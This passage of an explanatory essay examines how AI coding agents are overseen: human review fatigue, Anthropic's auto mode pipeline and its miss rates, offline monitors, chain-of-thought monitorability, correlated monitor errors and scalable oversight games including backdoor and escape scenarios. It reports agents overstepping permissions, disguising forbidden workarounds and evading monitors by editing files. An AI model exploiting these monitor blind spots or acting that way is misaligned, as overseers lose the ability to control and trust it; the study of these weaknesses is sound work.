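That is a reasonable way to use limited attention, as long as people do look at the riskier changes. Leaving tests unreviewed is more questionable. The tests Sumner relied on for Bun existed before his agents started. If an agent also writes or edits the tests and nobody reviews them, a weakened test can let a serious fault through later.

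Comments are another imperfect sign of attention. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merge faster than human ones, but that those from four of the five agents it studied get more comments. The paper interprets the extra comments as reviewers engaging more with agents' work. However, in the company that He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of all comments, so a comment count indicates human attention only if it excludes bots.

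### Why a flat revert rate is weak evidence

The share of pull requests at that company that reverted an earlier change declined slightly. If review had become much worse, one might expect that share to rise as more faulty changes got through. The share of pull requests that developers merged held fairly steady, falling from 91% to 85%, but this is hardly reassuring, because the merge rate would also be high if reviewers approved changes without looking.

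A revert requires a fault and somebody who notices it:

revert rate = share of changes that are faulty × share of faults that someone notices and reverts

Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes, 20 of which are faulty, and people revert half of the faulty ones. The revert rate is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. A year later the company merges 2,000 changes, 80 of which are faulty, but people now understand the software less well and revert only a quarter of the faulty ones. The revert rate is 20 in 2,000, still 1%, but 60 faulty changes from this batch remain in the software, compared with 10 from the first.

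Some faults, such as a refund rule that pays customers slightly too little, never lead to a revert because nobody notices them. In other cases, developers repair the faulty change with another one instead of reverting it. He and colleagues looked for such repairs and found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. This method would miss repairs made by a colleague or after the two weeks. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than other work, but the data don't show whether the bugs were old or came from the new code.

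The flat rate also has more reassuring explanations. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or human review may never have caught many of the faults that lead to a revert, in which case the company lost little protection by cutting back on it. He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and they say their measures miss defects, incidents and how hard the code will be to maintain. According to Diario TI, Anthropic's employment paper similarly found no difference between human and agent code in several signs of later correction or deletion, but acknowledges that these signs don't cover every aspect of quality.

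A count of serious incidents would be better evidence, because an incident does harm whether or not a reviewer spotted its cause. Little such data is public. Blockworks' newsletter *Friday Charts* repeats a report that Meta attributed a 40% increase in major technical and security incidents to coding agents. The claim is second-hand and doesn't include the number of changes Meta made. If Meta had made twice as many changes, 40% more incidents would mean fewer incidents per change, although users would still have suffered more of them.

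### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Overloaded reviewers could recover if they had less to review. Mitchell and colleagues, who extend Bainbridge's ironies of automation to AI agents, make the more pessimistic claim that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Some of the cited evidence concerns agents. In one study, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Developers have also said they feel distant from the code they have to review. These findings show people taking shortcuts, but they come from a single point in time, so they can't show that anyone got worse.

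Most of the other evidence is about using AI, not overseeing it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research that links long use of AI to weaker critical thinking, and early signs of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But letting a model write an essay is a different task from checking an agent's changes, as an engineer does. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) describes a survey of 132 Anthropic engineers that found concern about losing skills. That concern is consistent with the research, but it is not a measurement of skill loss.

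In the records from He and colleagues, the median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase in pull requests, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Limited time would explain this more simply than a lasting decline in reviewers' ability caused by supervising agents, which is an extrapolation. A reviewer with unchanged ability and time to examine three changes a month properly would produce the same pattern when twice as many arrive.

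The explanation matters because a tired or overloaded reviewer needs a break or fewer changes to review, while one who has lost her skill needs practice. To separate the two explanations, an experiment could follow for a year a group of engineers who supervise agents, give them all the same number of reviews, and have half of them write some software without AI every week. If the other half became worse at finding planted faults even when rested, that would strongly support Mitchell and colleagues.

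Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop between overseers and agents. A tired user approves a plan because its summary is fluent and confident, and the developer records the approval as a success. Training then favours agents that produce smooth, easily skimmed summaries, which give the next user even less reason to look closely. The loop can arise without anyone intending it, provided developers treat approval as a sign of good work. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a risk and have not observed it in a product. If users accept 93% of requests and many do so without looking, their approvals would be a poor guide for training.

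People may learn how closely to supervise agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise as it works. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This is a good reason to expect people to learn slowly, but it doesn't show that they can't learn. Experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more often may already be learning, and researchers could test this by planting actions for them to catch.

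## What can automated monitors catch, and what do they miss?

An automated monitor handles its thousandth request the same way as its first, so it doesn't develop the approval fatigue of users who accept 93% of Claude Code's requests. But it may lack the one fact that makes a command harmful, and when it inspects millions of actions, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce enough false alarms to hide the real failures.

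### From fixed rules to a person

Having a capable AI model think hard about every action would be slow and expensive. Companies therefore build a pipeline, in which cheap checks settle most cases and pass on the rest. Auto mode, the Claude Code feature that replaces most approval requests, works like this, according to Anthropic:

- Fixed rules: Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without further checks. So do edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo those later.
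- Fast filter: An AI model checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests, and gives a one-word answer without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
- Slower review: If the filter objects, the same model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding.
- Escalation: A blocked agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. If nobody is there to ask, the program ends the session.

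Suppose the engineer tells one of her 50 agents to tidy the database. It opens 30 files, which the rules allow, and then issues a command to delete the billing table. The fast filter flags the command because it destroys data. The slower review finds that her request never mentioned deleting anything, so it blocks the command. The agent might then list the tables that seem unused and ask her about them.

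The model that makes these decisions receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the monitor to approve something. It also removes the results of earlier commands, which may contain instructions planted by an outsider. This gives the monitor some of the independence that Mitchell and colleagues want for human overseers, but it can also deprive the monitor of useful evidence, such as an earlier search result showing that the billing system reads from the table.

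Anthropic also varied what it showed the monitor. The monitor was worse at catching agents that overstepped when it saw the explanations and results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the commands, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

### Before the action or afterwards

In auto mode, the agent's command doesn't run until the monitor allows it. Offline monitors instead read transcripts after the agents have acted. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how AI companies use offline monitoring on agents that do their internal work. An AI model flags suspicious transcripts, and human reviewers decide whether the activity is a concern and what to do about it.

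A gate can prevent harm, but it must work within moments, using only what has happened so far, and each false alarm interrupts the work. An offline monitor has more time and can read the whole transcript, so it can connect steps that each looked reasonable when the agent took them. But it detects harm only afterward, so it protects the company only if someone can still repair the damage. GovAI recommends that companies publish the delay between an attack and its detection. A two-day delay might be tolerable if the attack deleted a table that has a backup, but not if it leaked a password.

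### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on the 52 real cases of overstepping that it had collected. It also generated 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overstepping actions) | Misses (1,000 artificial leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
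| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower review removes about 95% of the false alarms, at the cost of letting through about five more of the 52 overstepping actions.

A miss rate of 17% means the monitor missed about nine of the 52 cases. With so few cases, a standard calculation puts the true rate anywhere between about 9% and 30%. That range assumes the 52 are typical, but they may not be, because they include only overstepping that someone noticed. If unnoticed cases are subtler, the monitor probably misses more of them. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast filter, and a system tends to do better on the cases used to tune it.

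In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a command that overwrites shared history, but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Saying "clean up the PR" (a pull request) is not consent to overwrite anything, nor does approving one action cover similar ones later. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

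In terms of the four steps of oversight, the monitor observed and understood the action but judged it wrongly. Better detection of dangerous commands won't help much, because the missing information is what the user meant. The monitor could ask her, but if it asked whenever it was unsure, she would be back to answering a stream of approval requests. Anthropic has since stopped relying on the monitor's reading of consent for one kind of action. Under the newer rules, auto mode should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who still wants to do this has to switch modes or run the command herself.

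Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with 128 prompts written to leave consent unclear. Each prompt had a plain aim but left open the target, extent or risk of the action. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones. More than a third of the 253 never reached the AI model because the agents made them by editing project files, which the fixed rules allow. The model reviewed the other 160, missing 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocking 31.9% of the harmless ones.

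Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because they built their tasks to be ambiguous and Anthropic's came from ordinary work. A monitor's miss rate depends on where it is used. It may be close to 17% at a company whose staff give careful instructions, and much higher at one whose staff type "sort this out". The highest miss rate, 92.9%, came from clean-up tasks in which the usual command wasn't available and the agents edited files to get the same effect.

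### Most flags are false

For a monitor with miss rate *m* and false-alarm rate *f*, and a base rate *b* of dangerous actions,

share of flags that are real = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The table applies auto mode's rates of 17% and 0.4% to a million actions.

| | If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous | If 1 in 100,000 is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions | 1,000 | 10 |
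| Caught | 830 | about 8 |
| Missed | 170 | about 2 |
| False alarms | about 4,000 | about 4,000 |
| Flags that are real | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 480 |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, and only the base rate differs. For half the flags in the right-hand column to be correct, the monitor could raise a false alarm on no more than about one in 120,000 harmless actions.

Because of the uncertainty in the 52 cases, Anthropic's test gives a poor idea of how much harm gets through, though a fair idea of how useful the flags are. In the left-hand column, a true miss rate of 9% would mean 90 missed actions and a rate of 30% would mean 300, while the share of flags that are real would only fall from about 19% to about 15%.

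If a person spent one minute on each flag, reviewing the left-hand column would take about 80 hours. Reviewing the right-hand column would take about 67 hours and turn up eight dangerous actions. Auto mode avoids this work by returning the block to the agent. After a false alarm, the agent usually has to retry once, and the engineer hears about it only if the blocks pile up. She also doesn't hear about most of the genuine catches. If an agent tries to delete the billing table, is blocked and then finds a safer route, she may never find out, although she would probably want to know.

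### Compared with people

The people whom auto mode replaces also make mistakes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the two by planting dangerous commands, a kind of test that Mitchell and colleagues propose for overseers. In an artificial environment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and once in each session the text of an approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

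Testers caught only six commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. At least for commands like these, having a person review each request adds almost nothing to what the monitor catches.

The test probably makes people look worse than they are in their own work, because the testers knew that the code wasn't theirs and had little to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which favors a monitor whose main weakness is judging what the user agreed to. In a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run.

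Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and the comparison leaves out any harm that the safety systems did not flag. This evidence is weaker than the experiment, though it supports the same conclusion.

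Some of the actions auto mode stops would do serious damage. Inside Anthropic, it blocked an agent that was about to shut down processes on about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Another agent, asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control.

Giving the monitor more facts can improve it. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode with artificial cases, Anthropic gave the monitor details such as whether a destination is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%, though Anthropic says this should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves.

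### A billion decisions and 50 cases a week

Anthropic's figures for August 2026 show how much a monitoring pipeline can reduce the work that reaches people. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of that month's billion or more agent decisions, or roughly 21,000. According to Business Today, an offline system then flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. Over the month, people examined about one high-priority case for every 4.5 million decisions.

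These figures measure how active the monitors were. They don't reveal the miss rate, because the number of blocks depends on three unknowns:

blocks = dangerous actions × (1 − miss rate) + harmless actions × false-alarm rate

Suppose 2,000 of the 21,000 blocks were false alarms and the other 19,000 stopped dangerous actions. If the agents attempted 20,000 dangerous actions, the monitor missed 1,000 of them, or 5%. If they attempted 200,000, it missed 181,000, or about 90%. Anthropic would publish the same figure of one in 47,000 in both cases.

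The figure does limit how high the false-alarm rate could be. Even if every block was a mistake, the monitor stopped no more than about one harmless action in 47,000. At auto mode's earlier false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a billion harmless decisions would have produced four million blocks, about 190 times the actual number. The monitor may have improved a great deal, or most of the decisions may have been trivial ones that no monitor would block. Anthropic may also have set it to block only at high confidence, which would make it miss more harmful actions.

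A company needs to plant failures to estimate how many its monitors miss. Anthropic and OpenAI plant artificial attacks in transcripts to test their offline monitors, but GovAI argues that outsiders can't judge the results. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. If a monitor flags 90 of 100 planted attacks, a filter passes on 60 of those, and reviewers recognise 45, the published catch rate is 90% but the effective rate is 45%. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but this is little evidence that it catches subtle cases if employees notice only the obvious ones.

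GovAI also wants companies to state what fraction of their systems' output the monitors inspect. An incident at Anthropic shows why, though it involved filters against misuse by people, not a monitor of agents. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article in Russian, reports that the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for 11 months on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. About 50,000 contractors used the platforms in that time, and about 133 million conversations passed through them. An internal setting had switched off the filters and the logging, so the traffic didn't appear in any monitoring system.

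Anthropic later had an AI model search the original transcripts. The search found 1,197 suspicious ones, 757 of them from the company's own teams, and no clear malicious use. There may therefore have been no harm, but nobody could have known that at the time. The filters caught nothing in these conversations, however well they did in tests. FirstEnergy's operators were in a similar position in 2003, when their alarm system had failed and they took the lack of alarms to mean the grid was healthy.

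### Automated code review

Automated code review catches a different kind of failure, in which the agent does what the user asked but writes software that contains a fault. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change to its software before the change becomes part of the main version. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat website, before they reached users.

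All of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so catching a third of them would have been a gain, though two thirds would still have reached users. The figure also has to be read alongside a false-alarm rate, because a reviewer that flagged every change would have caught every bug. The warnings would have helped only if engineers acted on them, which a retrospective test can't measure.

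In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured both kinds of error. They gave three Claude models 90 changes that AI agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 passed the project's usual tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a manual check of the labels. The models could read the code and run their own tests. The researchers varied a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers.

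| Model | Wrong changes accepted at low effort | Wrong changes accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, though for Sonnet the difference could be chance. Even the best setting let through nearly half of the wrong changes. Across all settings, the reviewers rejected about 9% of the correct changes. Their true performance may be better, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have demanded something the original request did not. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose software relies on such reviewers, so they had no obvious reason to understate the reviewers' performance.

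A reviewer this unreliable can still be useful, because faulty changes are far more common than dangerous commands. Shen and colleagues calculate that about one in six of the agent-written Django changes that pass the usual tests is wrong, or 167 out of 1,000. A reviewer that accepted 45% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones would let through 75 wrong changes, reducing the share of accepted changes that are wrong from about 17% to 9%. More than half of its rejections would be justified, compared with one in six of auto mode's flags in the earlier example. The company still could not treat the reviewer's approval as proof that a change works, especially if the reviewer and the agent that wrote the code come from the same model and tend to overlook the same faults.

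### What monitoring costs

Shen and colleagues ran 270 reviews with each model. Opus cost $23.30, or about nine cents per review, and Haiku cost $1.23, or about half a cent. If the engineer's fleet proposed 500 changes a day, Opus could review a day's changes for about $43, while a person who spent 15 minutes on each would need 125 hours.

Checking a single action takes less work than reviewing a whole change, but there are many more actions to check. A billion checks would cost about $4.6 million at Haiku's price per review and about $86 million at Opus's. A company monitoring at this scale therefore has good reason to put a cheap filter in front of the expensive model.

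*We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) gives an example of how monitoring in two stages saves computing. Anthropic's real-time filters for harmful answers once added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. The company reduced this to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough check only on what the light one flagged. For example, if a thorough check adds 23% wherever it runs, a light check adds 0.5%, and the light check flags 2% of traffic, the total is 0.5% + 2% × 23%, or just under 1%. The thorough check never runs on harmful answers that the light check misses, so this approach works only if the light check seldom misses them.

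Anthropic has made another check cheaper by having Claude assess each conversation right after answering. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that these assessments find 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Because the comparison is with the classifier's flags, it doesn't count harmful conversations that both checks miss.

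Monitoring actions now costs customers little in some products. Anthropic, for example, no longer charges users on most of its Claude Code plans for the extra computing that auto mode needs. That computing still has to be paid for, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions a "significant compute cost" for monitoring all customers' use of its GPT-6 Astra model with tools. Srikumar and Nguyen add the costs of storing records of everything agents do and of employing people who know enough to judge the alerts. A bank that uses agents to take on new clients, for example, needs someone who can tell a defensible decision from a discriminatory one. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend monitoring agents more heavily where a failure would do more damage, instead of recording everything at the same level.

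### Reading an agent's reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This text can give a monitor evidence that the action alone doesn't. If an agent about to delete a database table writes that the table's name looks old and that it hasn't checked whether anything still uses it, the monitor has a reason to block the deletion. Auto mode ignores this text so that a persuasive agent can't influence it, but OpenAI's monitors read it.

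OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of Astra, released in September, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test this, OpenAI's researchers have the model perform a task, then give a second model the reasoning, the actions or everything. They ask the second model a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint changed its answer or whether it cheated on a coding task that had no honest solution, and compare the reply with the known answer.

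Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those given only the actions. But monitors that read the reasoning, or everything, were generally less accurate with Astra than with Sol, while those given only the actions were more accurate with Astra.

Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less, and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closes when OpenAI compares longer pieces of reasoning, although it remains in a few tests. Wording plays a smaller part. In some of the impossible coding tasks, Astra described a forbidden workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol had more openly described it as getting round a restriction. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate.

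A more capable model may need to write out less of its reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from writing any reasoning, it could still do far more than earlier models under the same condition. If that continues, monitors will have less reasoning to read as agents take on harder work, even if no one intends it.

OpenAI argues that many highly destructive actions are incriminating even if a monitor can't see the agent's reasoning. A command that switches off a monitoring system is a clear example. Subtler failures are harder to identify. If an agent does poor work on a safety test, its actions alone may not show whether it was unable to do better or was holding back.

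The decline also complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. The company replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model, and its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra may have misbehaved about half as often, or the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. Most of OpenAI's examples of serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission or uploading private files, leave traces in the agent's actions, which are no harder to monitor than before. The improvement is therefore probably real, but testing the monitor on planted failures would show how much of Astra's misbehaviour it misses.

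## Who checks the monitors?

Suppose the engineer's company has an AI model read the transcripts of her 50 agents, because she can't. The model reports that nothing went wrong today. She could confirm this only by reading the transcripts herself, and if she asks a second model to check the first, she can't confirm the second report either. The regress objection is that people who cannot check a system may be equally unable to check the machine that checks it, and that adding another machine leaves the same problem.

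*The CASE Framework* (2026), a proposal for how businesses should govern their agents, warns that "an ungoverned governor fails silently". FirstEnergy's alarm software failed this way in 2003. The paper proposes measuring the oversight too, for example by timing the answers to escalated cases and rehearsing overrides. These measurements show whether the process runs, but not whether the monitor's verdicts are right. Someone still has to check the verdicts without relying on another unchecked machine.

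### When checking is easier than doing

The main reply to the objection is that people can often check work they could not have done. A formal proof is the clearest case. Each line follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules, so a program can check the lines one at a time, even if finding the proof took years. The part of the program that does the checking can be small enough for people to inspect. The result of the check doesn't depend on how clever the prover was or whether it was trying to deceive anyone.

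Suppose an agent rewrites a company's refund software and supplies a 5,000-line proof that the software never refunds a customer more than they paid. The engineer doesn't have to read the proof, but she does have to trust the proof checker, which is the same for every proof, and read the one sentence that the proof establishes. The chain of monitors checking monitors ends with that checker. She should read the sentence carefully, because it doesn't rule out refunds that are too small.

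Suppose an agent advises the company to sign a ten-year contract with a payment processor. The engineer can check the prices it quotes and the arithmetic. But whether the contract is wise depends on what payment services will cost in 2034, and by the time she finds out, the company will have spent the money. Even then, she will know only how this choice turned out, not how the alternatives would have. A second model could review the advice today, but it would also lack the 2034 prices, so its agreement would show only that another model rated the advice as plausible.

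Most of what agents do is harder to check than the proof and easier to check than the contract. Software is closer to the proof, since people can run it and see what happens. But checking can still be hard even when it is much easier than doing the work. The AI reviewers that Shen and colleagues tested could run the code, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong changes.

### Two monitors that miss the same things

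Where no proof is available, a company can add a second monitor and stop an action if either one objects. Auto mode missed 17% of the overstepping actions in Anthropic's test. If a second monitor also missed 17% and the two made their errors independently, both would miss 0.17 × 0.17, or about 3%. If they always missed the same cases, both would miss 17% and the company would have bought nothing. For two monitors with the same miss rate *m*,

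share that both miss = *m*² + *κ* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *κ* (kappa) measures how far their errors overlap, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones.

| Overlap (*κ*) | Dangerous actions that both monitors miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% |
| 0.25 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 9.9% |
| 1 | 17% |

The first monitor misses 17 of every 100 dangerous actions. With an overlap of 0.5, the second monitor catches 7 of those 17, compared with 14 if the two monitors' errors were independent. The second monitor also raises its own false alarms, which could double the number the engineer's agents encounter.

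People's errors can also overlap with a machine's. In Anthropic's test, paid testers refused only six of the 116 planted commands that auto mode let through. At their overall refusal rate, they would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's. Some dangerous commands are probably harder for both people and machines to recognise.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. On the first leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On the second,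 the figures were 42% and about 13%.

Buying the second monitor from a different company would help less than one might hope. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised two models' agreement by only about two percentage points on the first leaderboard and seven on the second. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

Random picking is a generous baseline, since a question may have one wrong answer that tempts everybody. The 60% also can't be used in the formula above. Two monitors that both call a dangerous command safe necessarily give the same wrong answer, so the relevant figure is how often both are wrong about the same command.

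Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, come closer to measuring that. They compare how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This measure equals the *κ* in the table when two monitors with equal miss rates give yes-or-no verdicts on dangerous actions. Goel and colleagues' full version also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its own group. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. They find this worrying because people will rely on AI overseers most when mistakes have become hard for people to see.

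They also had nine models judge 39 other models' answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%. Kim and colleagues explain that such results arise when a judge makes the same mistake as the model it is judging and so marks the wrong answer as correct. An agent's monitor could be lenient for the same reason if both run on similar models.

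All of this evidence comes from exam questions and from models that are now well behind the best. Neither paper tested monitors on agents' actions, so a company that wants to know how much its own two monitors overlap has to measure it. My guess is that what the monitors look at matters more than who built them.

A program that counts deleted rows in a database has little in common with a model that reads transcripts, so the two are very unlikely to make the same mistake for the same reason.

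### Weaker supervisors for stronger systems

Scalable oversight uses weaker or assisted supervisors to judge stronger systems. In one method, debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. The hope is that each model will expose the flaws in the other's case. In another method, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of small models on 15 language tasks. The weaker models, which had been specially trained, averaged 79.2% accuracy. The stronger models averaged 75.1% before learning from them and 82.5% afterward. They gained more on tasks where the two models in a pair made different mistakes.

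None of those students was trying to escape supervision. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set up games in which one player does try. A "Houdini" tries to defeat oversight and a "Guard" tries to stop it. Each AI model plays both roles against many opponents and earns a separate rating for each role, using the Elo system from chess:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400))

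A Guard with the same rating as its opponent wins half its games, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9%. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots answered better. They fitted lines to this comparison and used them to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general ability.

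| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the debater who is defending the true answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the other model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Success generally falls further in all four games as the gap grows.

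A chain of overseers may do better than a single one. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next, and so on up to the strongest. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose an overseer wins ten times in eleven against a system of equal general ability, each side's skill in the contest rises point for point with its general ability, and the strongest system is 800 points stronger than the trusted model.

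| Links in the chain | Success at each link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four links are much better than one, though the chain still fails two times in three. If the job favours neither side, a chain doesn't help. One link succeeds 1% of the time and two links succeed 0.8% of the time. Engels and colleagues also find that, in general, chains help when the overseer has the advantage against an equal, and a single link is best when the evader has the advantage.

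Multiplying the chances assumes that the links fail independently, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real links may not. A model that deceives its overseer at the first link becomes the overseer at the second. The risk also accumulates if a company runs such a chain for each new generation of models. If a single failure is permanent, a 1% chance of failure per generation becomes about a 50% chance after 69 generations.

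The games differ greatly from the engineer's fleet. Researchers told the models to be deceptive, and a model that can describe an escape in a story may be unable to carry one out. The hidden faults were often obvious to people. Stronger models did better at Backdoor Code mainly because more of their faults worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot. The Guards could not remove permissions and had no human colleagues. Real agents can spread an action over many files and days. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts, but comparing the games is useful because it suggests that making the overseer's job easier matters more than adding overseers.

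### Measuring what a monitor misses

Planted failures give the engineer a rough estimate of a monitor's miss rate. If her company plants 100 dangerous commands and the monitor misses 17, its true miss rate for such commands is probably between 11% and 26%. If it misses none, the rate could still be as high as 3%.

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI systems, describes a more elaborate version in its *Progress Report* (2026). It had agents attempt a hidden task alongside an ordinary one while another model tried to flag the hidden task. By varying the models, METR measured how detection depends on the relative strength of agent and monitor, much as Engels and colleagues did, but with agents carrying out tasks.

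Planted cases test the monitor only on the kinds of failure that somebody planted. To see what the monitor misses in ordinary traffic, people can label a random sample of the actions it let through. But when failures are rare, the sample has to be very large. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous and the monitor misses 17% of those, the company would have to examine about six million actions to find ten misses. At ten seconds each, that would take more than 16,000 hours.

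Sampling only the riskiest-looking 1% of actions would cut this to about 160 hours, if nearly all the dangerous actions are in that 1%. A row-by-row deletion or a wrong refund might not look risky enough to be sampled. Labellers also miss some dangerous actions, so the rate they report will tend to be too low.

Outside evaluators can check places that a company's own staff didn't think to check. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Such attacks don't measure how often a monitor misses what it should catch, because the attacker looks for its weakest points rather than its typical failures.

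All three methods miss failures that nobody has thought of. Suppose the company has tested its monitor on deletions, leaks and fraudulent payments, and an agent begins to calm angry customers by promising discounts that nobody approved. No planted case resembles this. A person labelling the transcript sees a polite reply to a complaint, and an outsider who came to test security has no reason to read it. The monitor's test scores do not fall. Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to ensure that results apply much beyond the settings in which researchers test a model. A miss rate covers only the failures on a particular list, and the company learns what the list left out when something goes wrong.

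### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged the same. These evaluators could test monitors on real traffic and ask employees what worries them.

Outside evaluation had usually involved much less. That month, METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 and had ten business days of remote access to the model for its own tests. METR drafted the summary, and Anthropic could then review and edit it.

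Control over publication was in dispute from the start. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

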